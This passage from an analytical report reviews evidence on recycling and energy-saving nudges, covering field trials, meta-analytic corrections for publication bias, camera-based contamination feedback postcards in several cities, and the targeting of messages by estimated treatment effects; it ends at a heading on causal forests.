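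Two messages used a descriptive norm, telling residents that more than 75% of families took part in parts of a nearby area, which was rich in one message and poor in the other. Three told residents that PRISMA would report their street's or area's participation to other people, such as those across the road. One appealed to "the Earth that God created for all", and another was an invitation from the municipality. Of the last two, one stressed the benefits for the environment and the other stressed that informal waste collectors would get formal jobs. About a third of households had given a valid phone number and were also sent the message by text, but roughly a fifth of the texts never arrived.

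None of the messages had a significant effect on participation. About half of the households took part, and the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 5 percentage points from any message.

The most important limitation is that PRISMA's canvassers also visited the control group, so the experiment measured only what the fliers added to a personal invitation, which is already a strong form of persuasion. As with the Boy Scouts in California, the visit itself may have accounted for most of any change in behaviour. The Peruvian messages might have had a larger effect if they had been the only contact.

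Chong and colleagues also found in their surveys that many residents saw no environmental benefit in the new service. Informal recyclers already picked reusable material out of bins and dumps, so sorting it at home seemed like extra work for the same result. This explanation is attractive because it accounts for the failure of all nine messages. If the problem had been that American ideas about norms or authority don't suit Peru, some messages should have done better than others.

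In a second experiment, the researchers gave free bins to about a third of 1,785 households that had already joined the service. The households given bins recycled more often and handed over more material, on average about 0.2 kg more according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network based at MIT. A sticker explaining what belonged in the bin made no clear difference to how well people took part. Weekly text reminders sent the evening before collection had no effect either.

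Reminders did work in Lima. Fuhrmann-Riebel, D'Exelle and colleagues (2024), in *Can Reminders Promote Regular Pro-Environmental Behavior?*, texted households in a well-off district on the morning of their recycling collection day. Observers followed the trucks and recorded which households had put out a bag, without the households knowing about the study. The main analysis covers 898 households that had joined the scheme since 2018, because people who joined earlier were more likely to have moved or changed their number. In the first three weeks, reminders raised the share that recycled at least once by about 5 percentage points, from 16%. In the next three weeks, households that still got reminders were 8 points ahead of the control group, while those whose reminders had stopped were 3 points ahead, a gap that could have been due to chance. In the last three weeks, which included a public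 holiday, there was no clear difference between continuing, stopping and restarting the texts.

Fuhrmann-Riebel and colleagues suggest that reminders failed in the earlier trial because households lacked bins. Another possible reason is that a reminder can help only people who would otherwise forget, and the earlier trial had fewer of them. Its households were already handing over recycling at 78% of visits before it began, while most of those in Lima hadn't recycled once in three weeks despite having signed up.

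### Kilometres instead of carbon dioxide

The largest recycling trial covered more than 380,000 households. Linyi Li, Rui Yan, Rowan Wang and Catherine Tucker ran it with a Chinese recycling company from June to August 2023. The company already sent customers statements showing how many kilograms they had recycled and how much carbon dioxide this had saved. For one group, the researchers changed only a few words, replacing the carbon figure with the equivalent reduction in driving distance. Vereckey reports that this raised the weight of recycling per household by 2.2%. Small cash rewards for reaching milestones raised it by 1.9%, and the two together raised it by only 1.2%.

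If the effects had added up, the combined group would have recycled about 4% more. The researchers suggest that the two approaches triggered competing motives, so that people thinking about money paid less attention to the environment. The trial can't confirm this explanation, but its result is a good reason not to assume that adding more techniques to a message will make it work better.

The 2.2% is also only the gain from a clearer message among people who were already recycling. The control group got a message too, so the figure doesn't show the effect of sending one. The researchers conclude that rewards cost more to run and do not outperform clearer wording, which is a more careful claim than Vereckey's headline that plain language "works better than cash".

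### Pooled averages

In *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action*, Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019) pooled 144 estimates of effects on environmental behaviour. They included only randomised field trials that measured what people did, not what they intended to do, and left out financial incentives and regulation. The average effect, which gives more weight to more precise results, was a change of *d* = 0.093 towards pro-environmental behaviour. With an effect of that size, about 54% of people who get a message behave more pro-environmentally than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

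The average effect fell from 0.335 in trials with up to 100 participants per group to 0.028 in those with at least 500. It was also higher among people who had volunteered (0.279) than among those who had not (0.040). Nisa and colleagues found no evidence that effects outlast the intervention, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out either lasting benefits or harm. Half of the interventions lasted a week or less, so the Opower trials are a better guide to persistence.

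Some other pooled averages are higher. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects of nudges in all fields, including food and finance, and found an average of *d* = 0.43. Two other teams corrected the same data for publication bias and found almost no effect. *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors* (Bergquist et al., 2023) pooled ten earlier meta-analyses, some of which included financial incentives, and found an average of 0.31, or 0.18 after correction. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov et al., 2026) reanalysed Nisa's 144 estimates and put the corrected average at 0.000.

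| Data | Covers | Average *d* | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisa and colleagues | Environmental behaviour, no incentives | 0.09 | 0.00 (Hardaker and colleagues) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Nudges in all fields | 0.43 | −0.01 (Szászi and colleagues) or 0.04 (Maier and colleagues) |
| Bergquist and colleagues | Climate-related behaviour, some incentives | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the correction, which has to estimate the results of trials that nobody can see.

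### Correcting for missing trials

Suppose researchers run 100 trials of the same recycling postcard, each with 50 households per group, and its true effect is *d* = 0.2. The standard error of each estimate is about √(2/50) = 0.2, so the estimates will vary widely. An estimate has to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant. On average, 17 trials will produce a significant estimate, and the mean of those estimates will be 0.50. The other 83 will have a mean of 0.14. The mean of all 100 will be 0.20, which is the true effect.

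If journals publish all the significant results but only one in five of the others, readers will see 17 significant trials and about 17 non-significant ones, and the average effect will be 0.32. That average is too high even though nobody has faked anything, because with samples this small, a trial of this postcard can reach significance only by overestimating its effect.

A selection model is designed to reverse this process. It assumes that the estimates would follow a bell curve if researchers published all of them, and that non-significant results have a lower, unknown chance of publication. A bell curve that produces 17 significant results here should produce many more than 17 non-significant ones, so the shortage suggests that some are missing. The software searches for the combination of average effect, spread and publication rate that makes the published results most probable. If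 the best-fitting publication rate is one in five, each published non-significant trial in effect represents five, and the corrected average is (17 × 0.50 + 85 × 0.14)/102 = 0.20.

Another kind of correction uses the sizes of the trials. The precision-effect test, or PET, fits a straight line to the trials' estimates plotted against their standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero, as if a trial had infinitely many participants. Suppose that trials with a standard error of 0.2 average *d* = 0.42 and those with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.22. The corrected effect is then *d* = 0.02. A related method, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error and would give 0.15 from the same two points. Both methods are reasonable, and it is hard to tell from a handful of small trials which one is right.

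Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) averages the results of several models, so researchers don't have to pick one method. The models differ in whether they assume the average effect is zero, whether they allow the true effect to vary between studies, and what kind of publication bias, if any, they include. RoBMA gives more weight to models under which the observed data are more probable. Suppose two models start with equal weight, and one estimates an effect of zero and the other 0.10. If the data are four times as probable under the first, the weights become 80% and 20%, and the averaged effect is 0.02.

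Using this method, Hardaker and colleagues found that the data were 63.5 times as probable with an average effect of zero as with a nonzero average effect. If both possibilities are considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the average effect is zero is 98.4%.

But this figure depends heavily on one model, PET, which got practically all of the weight in an average over many corrections. When the researchers removed PET and PEESE, leaving only the selection models, the estimate rose to 0.064 and the evidence no longer favoured either side. PET attributes the larger effects in small trials to bias. Bias surely explains some of them, but small trials may also use more intensive methods, such as home visits, or recruit keener people. Hardaker and colleagues acknowledge that such differences might account for part of the correction.

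The method is also poorly suited to telling a tiny effect from none. By default, it assumes that any average effect comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which gives effects between −0.03 and 0.03 only about a 2% chance. When Hardaker and colleagues halved the width of their assumptions, the figure of 63.5 fell to about 30, and when they doubled the width, it rose to about 117. It is fairly safe to conclude that the average is far below 0.2, but not that it is exactly zero.

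Nudges can have almost no effect on each household's electricity use and still save a useful amount in total, as the energy reports show. In the three programmes that Allcott and Rogers studied, electricity use had a standard deviation of about 15 kilowatt-hours a day. The average saving of 0.47 kilowatt-hours a day is therefore about *d* = 0.03, close to the 0.028 that Nisa and colleagues found in large trials. All 111 Opower sites had a positive estimated saving, so the effect is real. Opower sent letters to almost six million households in those trials, which together saved roughly a billion kilowatt-hours in the first year.

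The most direct way to deal with missing trials is to obtain all of them, as DellaVigna and Linos did in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) with 126 trials from two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for governments. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. The two groups of trials also differed in their topics and methods, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Few of the nudge units' trials were environmental, but this evidence doesn't depend on guessing the results of unpublished trials, and it also points to a small effect above zero.

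### One average for unlike interventions

Many researchers object to averaging the effects of nudges, because a default tariff, a poster and a smaller plate have little in common, and an average of zero could hide some that work very well. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* raises this objection to the two papers that corrected the Mertens data. Both emphasised an average near zero, and one was titled "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias". But their models also implied that true effects varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other.

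If true effects follow a bell curve, an average of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3 means that about 30% of nudges have a true effect above 0.2 and about 21% backfire by more than 0.2. The second figure is hard to believe, since 91% of the published estimates are positive. Researchers may have hidden many backfiring nudges, or the effects may not follow a bell curve, with most nudges doing very little and a few doing a lot. Replication Index points out that the published results fit both explanations.

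Its own solution is less convincing. It averages only the positive part of the estimated range, which gives *d* = 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in the other. These averages estimate how large the effect is when a nudge works, but a city choosing a postcard doesn't know in advance whether the postcard will work.

For environmental behaviour, the measured variation is much smaller. Hardaker and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.04 between studies, which would put nearly all true effects between −0.08 and 0.08. This estimate also depends on PET, which treats the difference between small and large trials as bias and so leaves less variation to explain. If the standard deviation were 0.11, the upper end of the uncertainty range, some true effects could be about 0.2.

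The Opower trials give a cleaner measure, because the letter hardly changed from place to place. First-year savings ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%. Their standard deviation was 0.45 percentage points, while the typical chance error was only 0.18, so most of the differences between sites were real. The average would therefore have been a poor guide for many utilities. Better targeting could exploit this variation, but choosing the right place for the same letter can achieve only so much, because even the best site saved just 2.63%.

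The objection is stronger where the interventions differ. After correction, Hardaker and colleagues put the average effect of plain information at 0.001, with strong evidence of no effect. For what Nisa and colleagues call nudges (changes to the surroundings, such as moving recycling bins closer), the corrected average was 0.169, and the data slightly favoured a real effect. Averaging the two types together could therefore hide a useful effect. But the evidence on nudges is thin, with only 11 estimates and 795 people in total.

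### Recycling

Recycling had the largest average effect of any behaviour in Nisa's review (*d* = 0.457), and Nisa and colleagues concluded that it was unusually easy to change. The choice of correction also matters more for recycling than for any other behaviour. RoBMA reduced the average to 0.020 when it used all its models, and the data moderately favoured no effect. The average was 0.439 when RoBMA used only the selection models, and the data were about 28 times as probable if there was a real effect as if there was none.

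The corrections give such different results because Nisa's 23 recycling estimates come from only 2,766 people, or about 120 per estimate. PET predicts the result of a very large recycling trial, but the data included none.

The Peruvian trial was larger than all of these combined, so it is a useful check. With half of the households taking part, a rise of 5 percentage points would be about *d* = 0.1. The researchers could therefore rule out effects a quarter as large as 0.457, at least for messages added to a visit. In China, the best message increased the weight of recycling by 2.2%. The reminders in Lima had a larger effect, roughly *d* = 0.15 to 0.2, but the trial was smaller and its participants had signed up to recycle and mostly weren't doing so. A plain recycling message probably has a small effect in general, and a larger one where people are willing but forgetful.

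Effort and confusion may matter more than motivation. The National Academies' *Municipal Solid Waste Recycling in the United States* (2025) attributes the gap between access to recycling and participation to unclear guidelines, a lack of convenient options and the effort people think recycling takes. The free bins in Peru reduced the effort, and they worked where the reminders did not. A photograph of a household's own mistake might reduce the confusion, which a general appeal to recycle more cannot do.

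Most of these trials measured whether people recycled or how much, so there is little direct evidence on contamination. The Chinese result is a change in weight, which contamination can also increase.

Small baseline effects also make it hard to prove that tailoring helps. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 40,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.028. Suppose a plain postcard improves sorting by *d* = 0.05 and a tailored one by *d* = 0.10. A trial would need about 12,600 households, half with each card, to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

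## Cameras that detect recycling errors and send feedback

Cameras on collection trucks can let a city show each household what it got wrong, whereas most recycling campaigns send everyone the same list of rules. Trials of this kind of feedback have mostly reported that contamination fell by about 10 to 25%. But in the best trial, people rather than cameras checked the carts, and the camera trials have serious weaknesses.

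### From the cart to the postcard

Suppose a household puts out loose cans and one plastic bag full of bottles. As the truck's arm tips the cart, a camera photographs the load falling into the hopper, the compartment where material lands before the truck crushes it. Software searches the images for contaminants, such as the bag. According to *Recycling Contamination & Machine Learning*, a slide presentation by Prairie Robotics, the company behind the East Lansing system, the system identifies the address using a GPS position, a second camera facing the street and a map. The household then gets a message about its mistake.

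A hopper camera records more of a loose load than an inspector sees by just lifting the lid, but it can't record what is inside a closed bag. The software would miss a battery in a bag of bottles, although the bag itself could still trigger a postcard. For waste that people usually bag, manual audits are still "the gold standard", according to a Waste Management Review article on one camera system.

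*ContamiNet* (Ibrahim, Schnirel and colleagues, 2019) describes an early classifier built with the San Francisco waste company Recology. The software estimates how likely a photo is to contain each item on a list. The researchers trained it on 27,342 photos labelled by Recology's staff and tested it on 400 more that four experts had each labelled. Given one photo with an item and one without, it gave the right photo the higher score about 86% of the time. The experts reached 88% when judged against each other.

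The software matched the experts that closely only after the researchers excluded rare items. With all the labels included, its score was 74%. Plastic bags appeared in 12,049 photos and batteries in four, so the software had almost no examples of one of the most dangerous contaminants. The experts also disagreed about what the photos showed. In one photo, only one of the four experts recorded plastic film, and two recorded gloves.

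Crowded loads were still difficult a few years later. *Contamination detection from highly cluttered waste scenes using computer vision* (2024) compared several models, and the best had a mean average precision of 0.463. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when software finds and locates more items with fewer false alarms. Neither paper tested Prairie Robotics' software, which may do better, particularly if it only has to find a few common items.

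Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many mistaken postcards. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 loads contain a plastic bag, and that the software flags 90% of these loads but also 2% of the clean ones. It will flag 108 loads correctly and about 18 wrongly, so about one in seven flagged loads will be clean. If residents improve until only 60 loads contain a bag, the proportion will rise to about one in four.

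Waiting for a second flag before sending feedback reduces these errors. With the same 2% rate, about 22% of households that never make a mistake would be flagged at least once in 12 collections, but only about 2% would be flagged twice. This assumes that the errors are random, whereas a household that always uses a white paper sack might trigger the same error every week. Waiting also delays feedback to people who do make mistakes. Under East Lansing's compromise, one bagged load was enough for a postcard, but loose items had to turn up twice.

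If the software mistakes a resident's paper sack for plastic, the resident may stop recycling paper sacks, though the photograph gives them a chance to spot the error. If it misses a bag, the household may take the lack of a postcard as approval. A wrong address does both kinds of harm, because an innocent neighbour gets the postcard and the household responsible gets nothing. In East Lansing Info's *Q&A With Environmental Specialist Cliff Walls*, Walls said the city's system sent no postcard when the address was uncertain. Under this rule, more households are missed but fewer are falsely accused.

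The 0.5% error rate that officials have given for East Lansing probably counts only complaints. Michigan's government wrote in *High-tech tools promise residential recycling improvements*, its announcement of a similar pilot in Bay City, that fewer than 0.5% of households that get a notification typically report an error. Many people would throw away a mistaken postcard without reporting it. If only one in ten complained, the true error rate would be ten times as high.

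### The East Lansing results

The Recycling Partnership divided East Lansing's collection routes into three groups and sent all 7,000 households a leaflet about what they could recycle. For the next 12 weeks, from January to April 2023, one group got no further feedback, while households in the other two got a photo postcard with either the educational or the emotional message whenever they met the threshold. The trial therefore measured what a personal postcard adds to a general leaflet, a harder test than comparing the postcard with no information at all.

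Households that got at least one educational postcard had 11% less contamination each time they put out their carts than the control group, and those that got at least one emotional postcard had 23% less. The educational group was also 32% more likely to put out its carts, and the emotional group 45% more likely. The Recycling Partnership published no margins of error for these figures. Because it assigned whole routes rather than individual households to each group, one unusual street or a block of student housing could account for some of the gap between the two messages.

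The rise in set-outs makes the fall in contamination hard to interpret. Suppose a household used to put out ten carts containing ten plastic bags in total, and now spreads the same material over 14.5 carts. Its contamination per set-out has fallen by 31%, even though it sorts the same way. More frequent set-outs could therefore explain the whole fall. But if each cart is as full as before, the household is recycling more and sorting it better, although the sorting plant still gets about 12% more contaminants from it (1.45 × 0.77 = 1.12). The analysts would have needed the weight of each load to distinguish these possibilities.

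Auditors at the sorting plant measured the city's recycling as a whole and found that contamination fell from 14.7% to 11.4%, a relative fall of 22.5%. The postcards alone can't explain a fall this large if the cameras' estimates are right. If the three groups started with equal contamination, the two treated groups cut theirs by 11% and 23%, and the control group's stayed the same, the city-wide fall would be about 11%, half of what the auditors found. It would be even smaller if only the households that got postcards improved. The general leaflet may explain some of the difference. The cameras also looked for only a few kinds of contaminant, while the auditors measured all of them.

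East Lansing's fall of 3.3 percentage points could easily be partly due to chance, because the auditors did not measure another city over the same period and contamination rates can change a lot without any camera project. In Kansas, the City of Lawrence's *Latest audit finds 3,700 pounds of trash in Lawrence recycling carts* (2026) reports a rise from 15.1% to 17.5% between successive audits. Routledge's *Recycle BC Contamination Reduction Order* (2026) reports that the rate in Nanaimo, British Columbia, jumped from 5.4% to 18.2% in one quarter, largely because of a few loads with a lot of metal and other heavy material.

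The project cost $2.80 per household for printing, cameras and software, or about $19,600 in total if that figure covers all 7,000 households. The Recycling Partnership counted 1,853 photo postcards, so each would have cost more than $10. Most of the money presumably paid for equipment that the city could have kept using.

A year later, the project's organisers surveyed residents, partly to find out whether they thought the photographs went too far. Of those who replied, 76% said the postcard was helpful, and 69% of those asked about receiving one felt positive about it. But only 418 people replied, or 5.9% of households, and 88% of them had at least a four-year degree, so the survey is a poor measure of opinion across the city. It is some evidence that the postcards didn't cause widespread anger, although residents who distrusted the city might have ignored its survey. Being comfortable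 with a blurred photograph of a plastic bag also doesn't mean accepting every use of truck cameras, such as flagging code violations at people's homes, which TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026) describes.

### An immediate fall of 63%

McKie and colleagues report a much larger figure in the project's research paper. They found that the postcards immediately reduced contamination by 63% compared with the control group, but that the improvement needed continued effort to last. They suggest sending periodic refreshers.

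A large initial effect that fades quickly could explain both sets of results. If contamination fell by 63% at first and the effect then halved every two weeks, the average reduction over 12 weekly collections would be about 18%, roughly midway between 11% and 23%. McKie and colleagues found that the emotional message had 10% more impact overall than the informational one. If they mean percentage points, this is close to the 12-point gap between The Recycling Partnership's figures, which suggests its figures are averages over a longer period.

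But The Recycling Partnership says contamination kept falling for six months after the postcards stopped. According to its own description of the methods, though, measurement of contaminants ended one month after the postcards. From May, the city was also sending other mailings to households that rarely recycled, which might explain any later improvement. The warning that the effect fades without refreshers is more plausible, since it matches the backsliding after home energy reports.

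The sources also disagree about how many messages households got. McKie and colleagues describe more than 20,000 nudges to 1,800 households, or about 11 each. The Recycling Partnership's 1,853 postcards would be about one each for a similar number of households. Walls put the total at over 5,000, which might include the three later mailings to 1,727 households. The published accounts leave it unclear whether the immediate 63% reduction followed one postcard, which would be remarkable, or a postcard almost every fortnight, which would be easier to believe but much more expensive to maintain.

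### Households picked after a bad week

A postcard system contacts people just after they make a recycling error, when they are likely to improve anyway. This is another case of regression to the mean, and the effect can be very large.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, 900 have a 10% chance of putting a plastic bag in their recycling in any week, and the other 100 have an 80% chance. In the first week, about 170 households do so and are flagged, 90 from the first group and 80 from the second. Without any feedback, about 73 of those 170 will do it again the next week (10% of the 90 and 80% of the 80). Contamination among the flagged households has fallen by 57%, but nobody's habits have changed, and the town is still putting out about 170 bags a week.

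The East Lansing cameras also covered the control routes, so the software could have recorded which control households would have qualified for a postcard. Comparing those households with the ones that got a postcard would have removed this illusion. Neither The Recycling Partnership nor McKie and colleagues, in their summary, say whether the analysts did this or used every household on the control routes.

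If the analysis included every household, the bias depends on the calculation. Comparing each group's change over time would exaggerate the benefit, because only the postcard group was picked after a bad week. Comparing contamination levels at the end would probably understate it, because the postcard group started out worse. The set-out figures have a similar problem, because a household that puts out its cart every week has more chances to be caught making an error than one that does so monthly. Households with postcards would therefore tend to have higher set-out rates even if the postcards did nothing.

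Another weakness is that the same cameras triggered the postcards and measured the results. A resident who starts hiding plastic bags inside a cardboard box would count as a success. Conversely, a household that follows the advice and stops bagging its recycling may appear to get worse, because the camera can now detect polystyrene that the bags had hidden. Independent audits of a random sample of carts, from households with and without postcards, would catch both errors. East Lansing's audits couldn't, because they mixed all three groups together.

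### The Central Okanagan pilot

The Central Okanagan pilot in British Columbia also reported a 23% reduction, but on weaker evidence. Four trucks with Prairie Robotics' cameras served about 20,000 homes from October 2023. iNFOnews.ca's *Big Brother is using AI to spy on your recycling bin* describes six weeks of secret baseline measurement, six weeks of postcards and six weeks of follow-up. Half of the postcards listed what to keep out of the cart and half listed what to put in. The pilot could therefore compare the two messages, but it had no group without postcards.

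Keeping the baseline secret was sensible, because residents might have behaved better if they had known about the cameras. But the three periods covered different parts of the winter, with Christmas in between, and the regional district already had a plan to reduce contamination after high levels had led to fines. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the cameras from the effects of the season and that plan.

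In the pilot, 35.6% of residents changed their behaviour after one postcard. According to Techcouver (2024), the pilot's report called them "learners" because they got a postcard about a mistake and then did better in later collections. Many households would also do better after a mistake without a postcard. In the imaginary town above, 97 of the 170 flagged households would look like learners a week later.

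The pilot gives better evidence of how unevenly mistakes are spread across households. Regional District of Central Okanagan's *AI powered recycling technology becomes permanent in Central Okanagan* attributes over a third of the contamination to 6.7% of households. Prairie Robotics reports that in an earlier project, 11% of households accounted for 35% of the contamination. A short observation period exaggerates this concentration, because some households will have looked worse than usual by chance, but a city could clearly save effort by focusing on the households that keep making mistakes.

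Later changes will make the cameras' effect even harder to isolate. Vernon Matters' *RDCO urges residents to cut contamination in curbside recycling* (2025) reports that audits showed contamination falling, but also that staff had inspected more than 9,000 carts by hand in 2024 and that trucks would not empty carts with repeated contamination. The postcards were also no longer pure nudges, since Global News' *AI tech identifies Central Okanagan properties and hazardous material in their bins* (2025) reports that they had become warnings that fines might follow.

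The definition of contamination has changed. Global News' *Artificial intelligence roots out sloppy recyclers in Central Okanagan* listed flexible plastics, such as grocery and crisp bags, among the pilot's top three contaminants. The region was due to start accepting them at the kerb in May 2026, according to Recycling Monster's *Recycle BC to Launch Expanded Curbside Recycling Program in Central Okanagan*. Measured contamination could therefore drop sharply without anyone sorting differently, and a classifier still using the old rules would flag correct sorting as a mistake.

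### Tags and refusals

The strongest evidence that telling households about their own mistakes works comes from San José, California, where staff check recycling carts by hand instead of using truck cameras. They lift the lids at the kerb, look at the top layer and leave either a "Good Job" tag or an "Oops" tag that specifies the problem. In a randomised trial, a single tagging reduced contamination by 19% one to two weeks later, according to Bloomberg Cities Idea Exchange's *Recycling Contamination*. Because the trial was randomised, regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

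The "Oops" tags produced the improvement, while conversations between staff and residents made no apparent difference. This is encouraging for automated postcards because it suggests that feedback matters more than meeting a person. But residents started those conversations themselves, so they may have been unusually keen recyclers with little to correct. The trial also doesn't show whether the effect lasted beyond two weeks.

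As in East Lansing, the city-wide figures show a larger improvement than the trial. The City of San José's *Single-Family Recycling Cart Tagging Program* credits residents and direct education for a fall in contamination from 57% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, a relative fall of 28%. But tagging only began in March 2024. Even if every household had received a tag and improved by 19%, contamination would have been about 46%, so something else must have contributed, or the two studies measured somewhat different samples.

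*How Do Curbside Feedback Tactics Impact Households' Recycling Performance?* (McKie, Chandrasekaran and Venkataraman, 2024) analysed 25,359 inspections of 11,899 households' carts in Columbus, Ohio, in 2019. Inspectors who found contamination left a tag explaining the mistake, and in some cases also took the harsher step of refusing to let the truck empty the cart. Tags alone were not associated with any overall improvement. After a refusal, the severity of contamination fell by 59% and households were 75% less likely to commit another violation.

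*Kicking Contamination from the Curb* (McKie, 2022) defines "severity" as the number of categories of contaminant in a cart. A household that stopped putting out food and clothing but still put out three plastic bags would go from three categories to one. The 59% is therefore not a reduction in weight, and it isn't directly comparable with the figures from the other cities.

The Columbus researchers analysed existing inspections instead of assigning responses at random, so regression to the mean is a concern here too. It can't easily explain the whole result, because inspectors also left warnings after finding a bad cart, and those households didn't improve. But if inspectors refused the worst carts, regression to the mean would have been larger for those households. McKie also found that tags helped in higher-income areas, which may partly explain San José's better result. San José's trial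 is stronger evidence that tags work at least briefly, but the Columbus results are a reason to doubt that they work everywhere.

| Programme | Who checked the carts | Comparison | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Lansing, educational postcard | Truck cameras | Other routes | 11% per set-out |
| East Lansing, emotional postcard | Truck cameras | Other routes | 23% per set-out |
| Central Okanagan | Truck cameras | Before and after | 23% |
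| San José, tags | Staff | Randomised trial | 19% after one to two weeks |
| Columbus, tags only | Inspectors | Statistical analysis of inspections | None found |
| Columbus, refusals | Inspectors | Statistical analysis of inspections | 59% fewer categories |

Refusing contaminated carts in Columbus did not generally put people off recycling, although it could reduce how often carts were put out in areas with older residents. It worked best on "aspirational contaminants", such as plastic bags and takeaway containers, which people hope are recyclable. In an interview, *Q&A* (2024), McKie said the team found no evidence that it would work well on ordinary rubbish or bagged and bulky items. Feedback can teach people the rules, but some may put rubbish in the recycling cart for other reasons, such as a full rubbish bin.

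Some households use the recycling cart as a second rubbish bin, according to the Solid Waste Association of North America (SWANA), a trade body. Contamination in this group rose from 23% to 28% when one programme replaced small bins with carts, despite extensive education (Resource Recycling, 2021). SWANA concluded that more education was unlikely to help. It may be right, but the carts may also have caused the rise by giving people more room for rubbish. If so, providing a larger rubbish bin might reduce contamination more than sending another postcard.

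### What the cameras add

Walls said the East Lansing system was just as effective as manual inspection. But the pilot had no group that got tags from inspectors, so it could not compare the two methods directly. The reported reductions in East Lansing and San José are similar, but the cities also differed in their residents, their starting contamination levels and the way they measured the results.

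It is even less clear whether the photograph makes the message stronger. There is good reason to expect that it would, because it corrects a specific mistake and is hard to deny. Valentic (2025), in *Study links tagging tactics to lower contamination rates*, quotes SWANA's research director, who says that tags work when they identify the specific contaminant and that tagging "for the sake of tagging" has little impact. But an inspector can identify the contaminant without a photograph, by writing "plastic bag" on a tag. None of these four programmes isolated the photograph's effect, which would require sending half of the flagged households a postcard with the photograph and the other half the same postcard with the mistake only described in words.

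Cameras have a clearer advantage in coverage. San José's staff check carts from six to ten in the morning, and Central Okanagan's 9,000 manual inspections in a year amount to less than one for every two homes on the pilot's routes. A truck camera can check every cart at every collection, so a programme can notice repeated mistakes, send a second message when the effect of the first fades and thank a household that has improved.

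Whether cameras save money depends on what a city would otherwise do. SWANA puts manual inspection and tagging at $1.50 to $2.50 per household a year, slightly less than East Lansing's $2.80. But Craig Wittig of The Recycling Partnership told Waste Dive that manual audits can cost up to twice as much as installing truck cameras. Both could be right, because a city can inspect each cart once or many times. Cameras are probably much cheaper per cart checked. But a city should care about the cost per tonne of contamination removed, and the available figures don't show which method is better on that measure.

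Manual inspection can pay for itself. In Fort Worth, Texas, contamination fell from 28% to 21%, which saved the city about $474,000 a year, roughly the cost of its six inspectors, according to Valentic. A camera system with a similar effect could save more because it would need fewer staff, but the Texas figures are another before-and-after comparison. The inspectors could also refuse a contaminated cart, whereas a hopper camera photographs the load too late for that, when the cart is already tipping into the truck, as Wittig pointed out.

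A city could combine the two by using cameras to find repeat offenders and then sending staff to check their carts before the next collection. This would reserve the strongest response for the few households that cause much of the problem, and spare those that made one mistake. A false positive could do more harm, since a wrongly flagged household might lose its collection instead of just getting an annoying postcard, but the staff check would remove most of that risk.

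Tacoma, Washington, could produce better evidence about the postcards alone. The City of Tacoma (2025) began a two-year camera pilot with Prairie Robotics in August 2025, with a $1.8 million federal grant. The pilot has no penalties, and the city planned to add routes in phases over a year and review the project in June 2027, according to Recycling Today. If the city chose the order of the routes at random and recorded contamination on all of them from the start, the later routes could serve as a control group for the earlier ones.

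## Algorithms that decide who gets which message

The systems in East Lansing and Central Okanagan sent postcards to households that had made a sorting mistake. This rule works well only if a postcard changes what the worst sorters do. Some of them are confused about plastic bags and will stop when they see the photograph, but others use the cart as a second rubbish bin and will carry on. A model that predicted contamination perfectly would put both kinds of household at the top of its list.

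### Predicting behaviour and predicting response

The difference matters a lot in practice, at least for student aid. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed a trial at the City University of New York in which a random half of about 25,000 students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers also estimated the effect of reminding only half of the students. Reminding a random half would have produced half the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminding the half least likely to file without a reminder would have produced less than a third of that benefit, and reminding the half with the largest estimated responses would have produced 68%.

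Students who were very unlikely to file mostly ignored the reminders. The researchers got their best result, about 75% of the benefit, from a simple model in which a reminder shifts everyone's log-odds of filing by the same amount. Under such a model, a weak nudge works best on people who are undecided. For example, a shift of 0.3 raises a 50% chance of filing to about 57%, but a 5% chance to less than 7% and a 95% chance to just over 96%.

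To define what a targeting system should estimate, let Y be 1 if a household's next cart is clean and 0 if it isn't. Y(1) is the result if the household gets a postcard, Y(0) is the result if it doesn't, and X is what the city knows about the household. The conditional treatment effect is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the average effect of the postcard on households with characteristics x. A model that predicts who sorts badly estimates only E[Y(0) | X = x], which is how those households behave without a postcard.

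Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same household. But a randomised trial sends the postcard to households chosen at random, so the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated households with characteristics x is an estimate of τ(x).

The city should send a postcard when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If a clean cart saves $10 and a postcard costs 50 cents, the city should send one to every household where it would raise the chance of a clean cart by more than 5 percentage points. These households may or may not include the worst sorters.

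### Two messages and two groups

When there are several messages, each has its own τ(x), and the system should send each household the one with the largest net benefit. Suppose a town has 600 households that are confused about the rules and 400 that know the rules but forget to follow them. The town can send instructions or a reminder, and both cost the same.

| Policy | Effect on the confused | Effect on the forgetful | Extra clean carts |
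|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for everyone | +6 points | 0 | 36 |
| Reminder for everyone | +1 point | +5 points | 26 |
| Instructions for the confused, reminder for the forgetful | +6 points | +5 points | 56 |

The best single message produces 36 extra clean carts, and the targeted rule produces 56. Targeting does better only because each message works better in one of the two groups. If instructions worked better than the reminder in both groups, everyone should get instructions, even if the size of the effect varied widely. Evidence that people respond differently to a message therefore does not by itself show that they should get different messages.

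### How a causal forest estimates the effects

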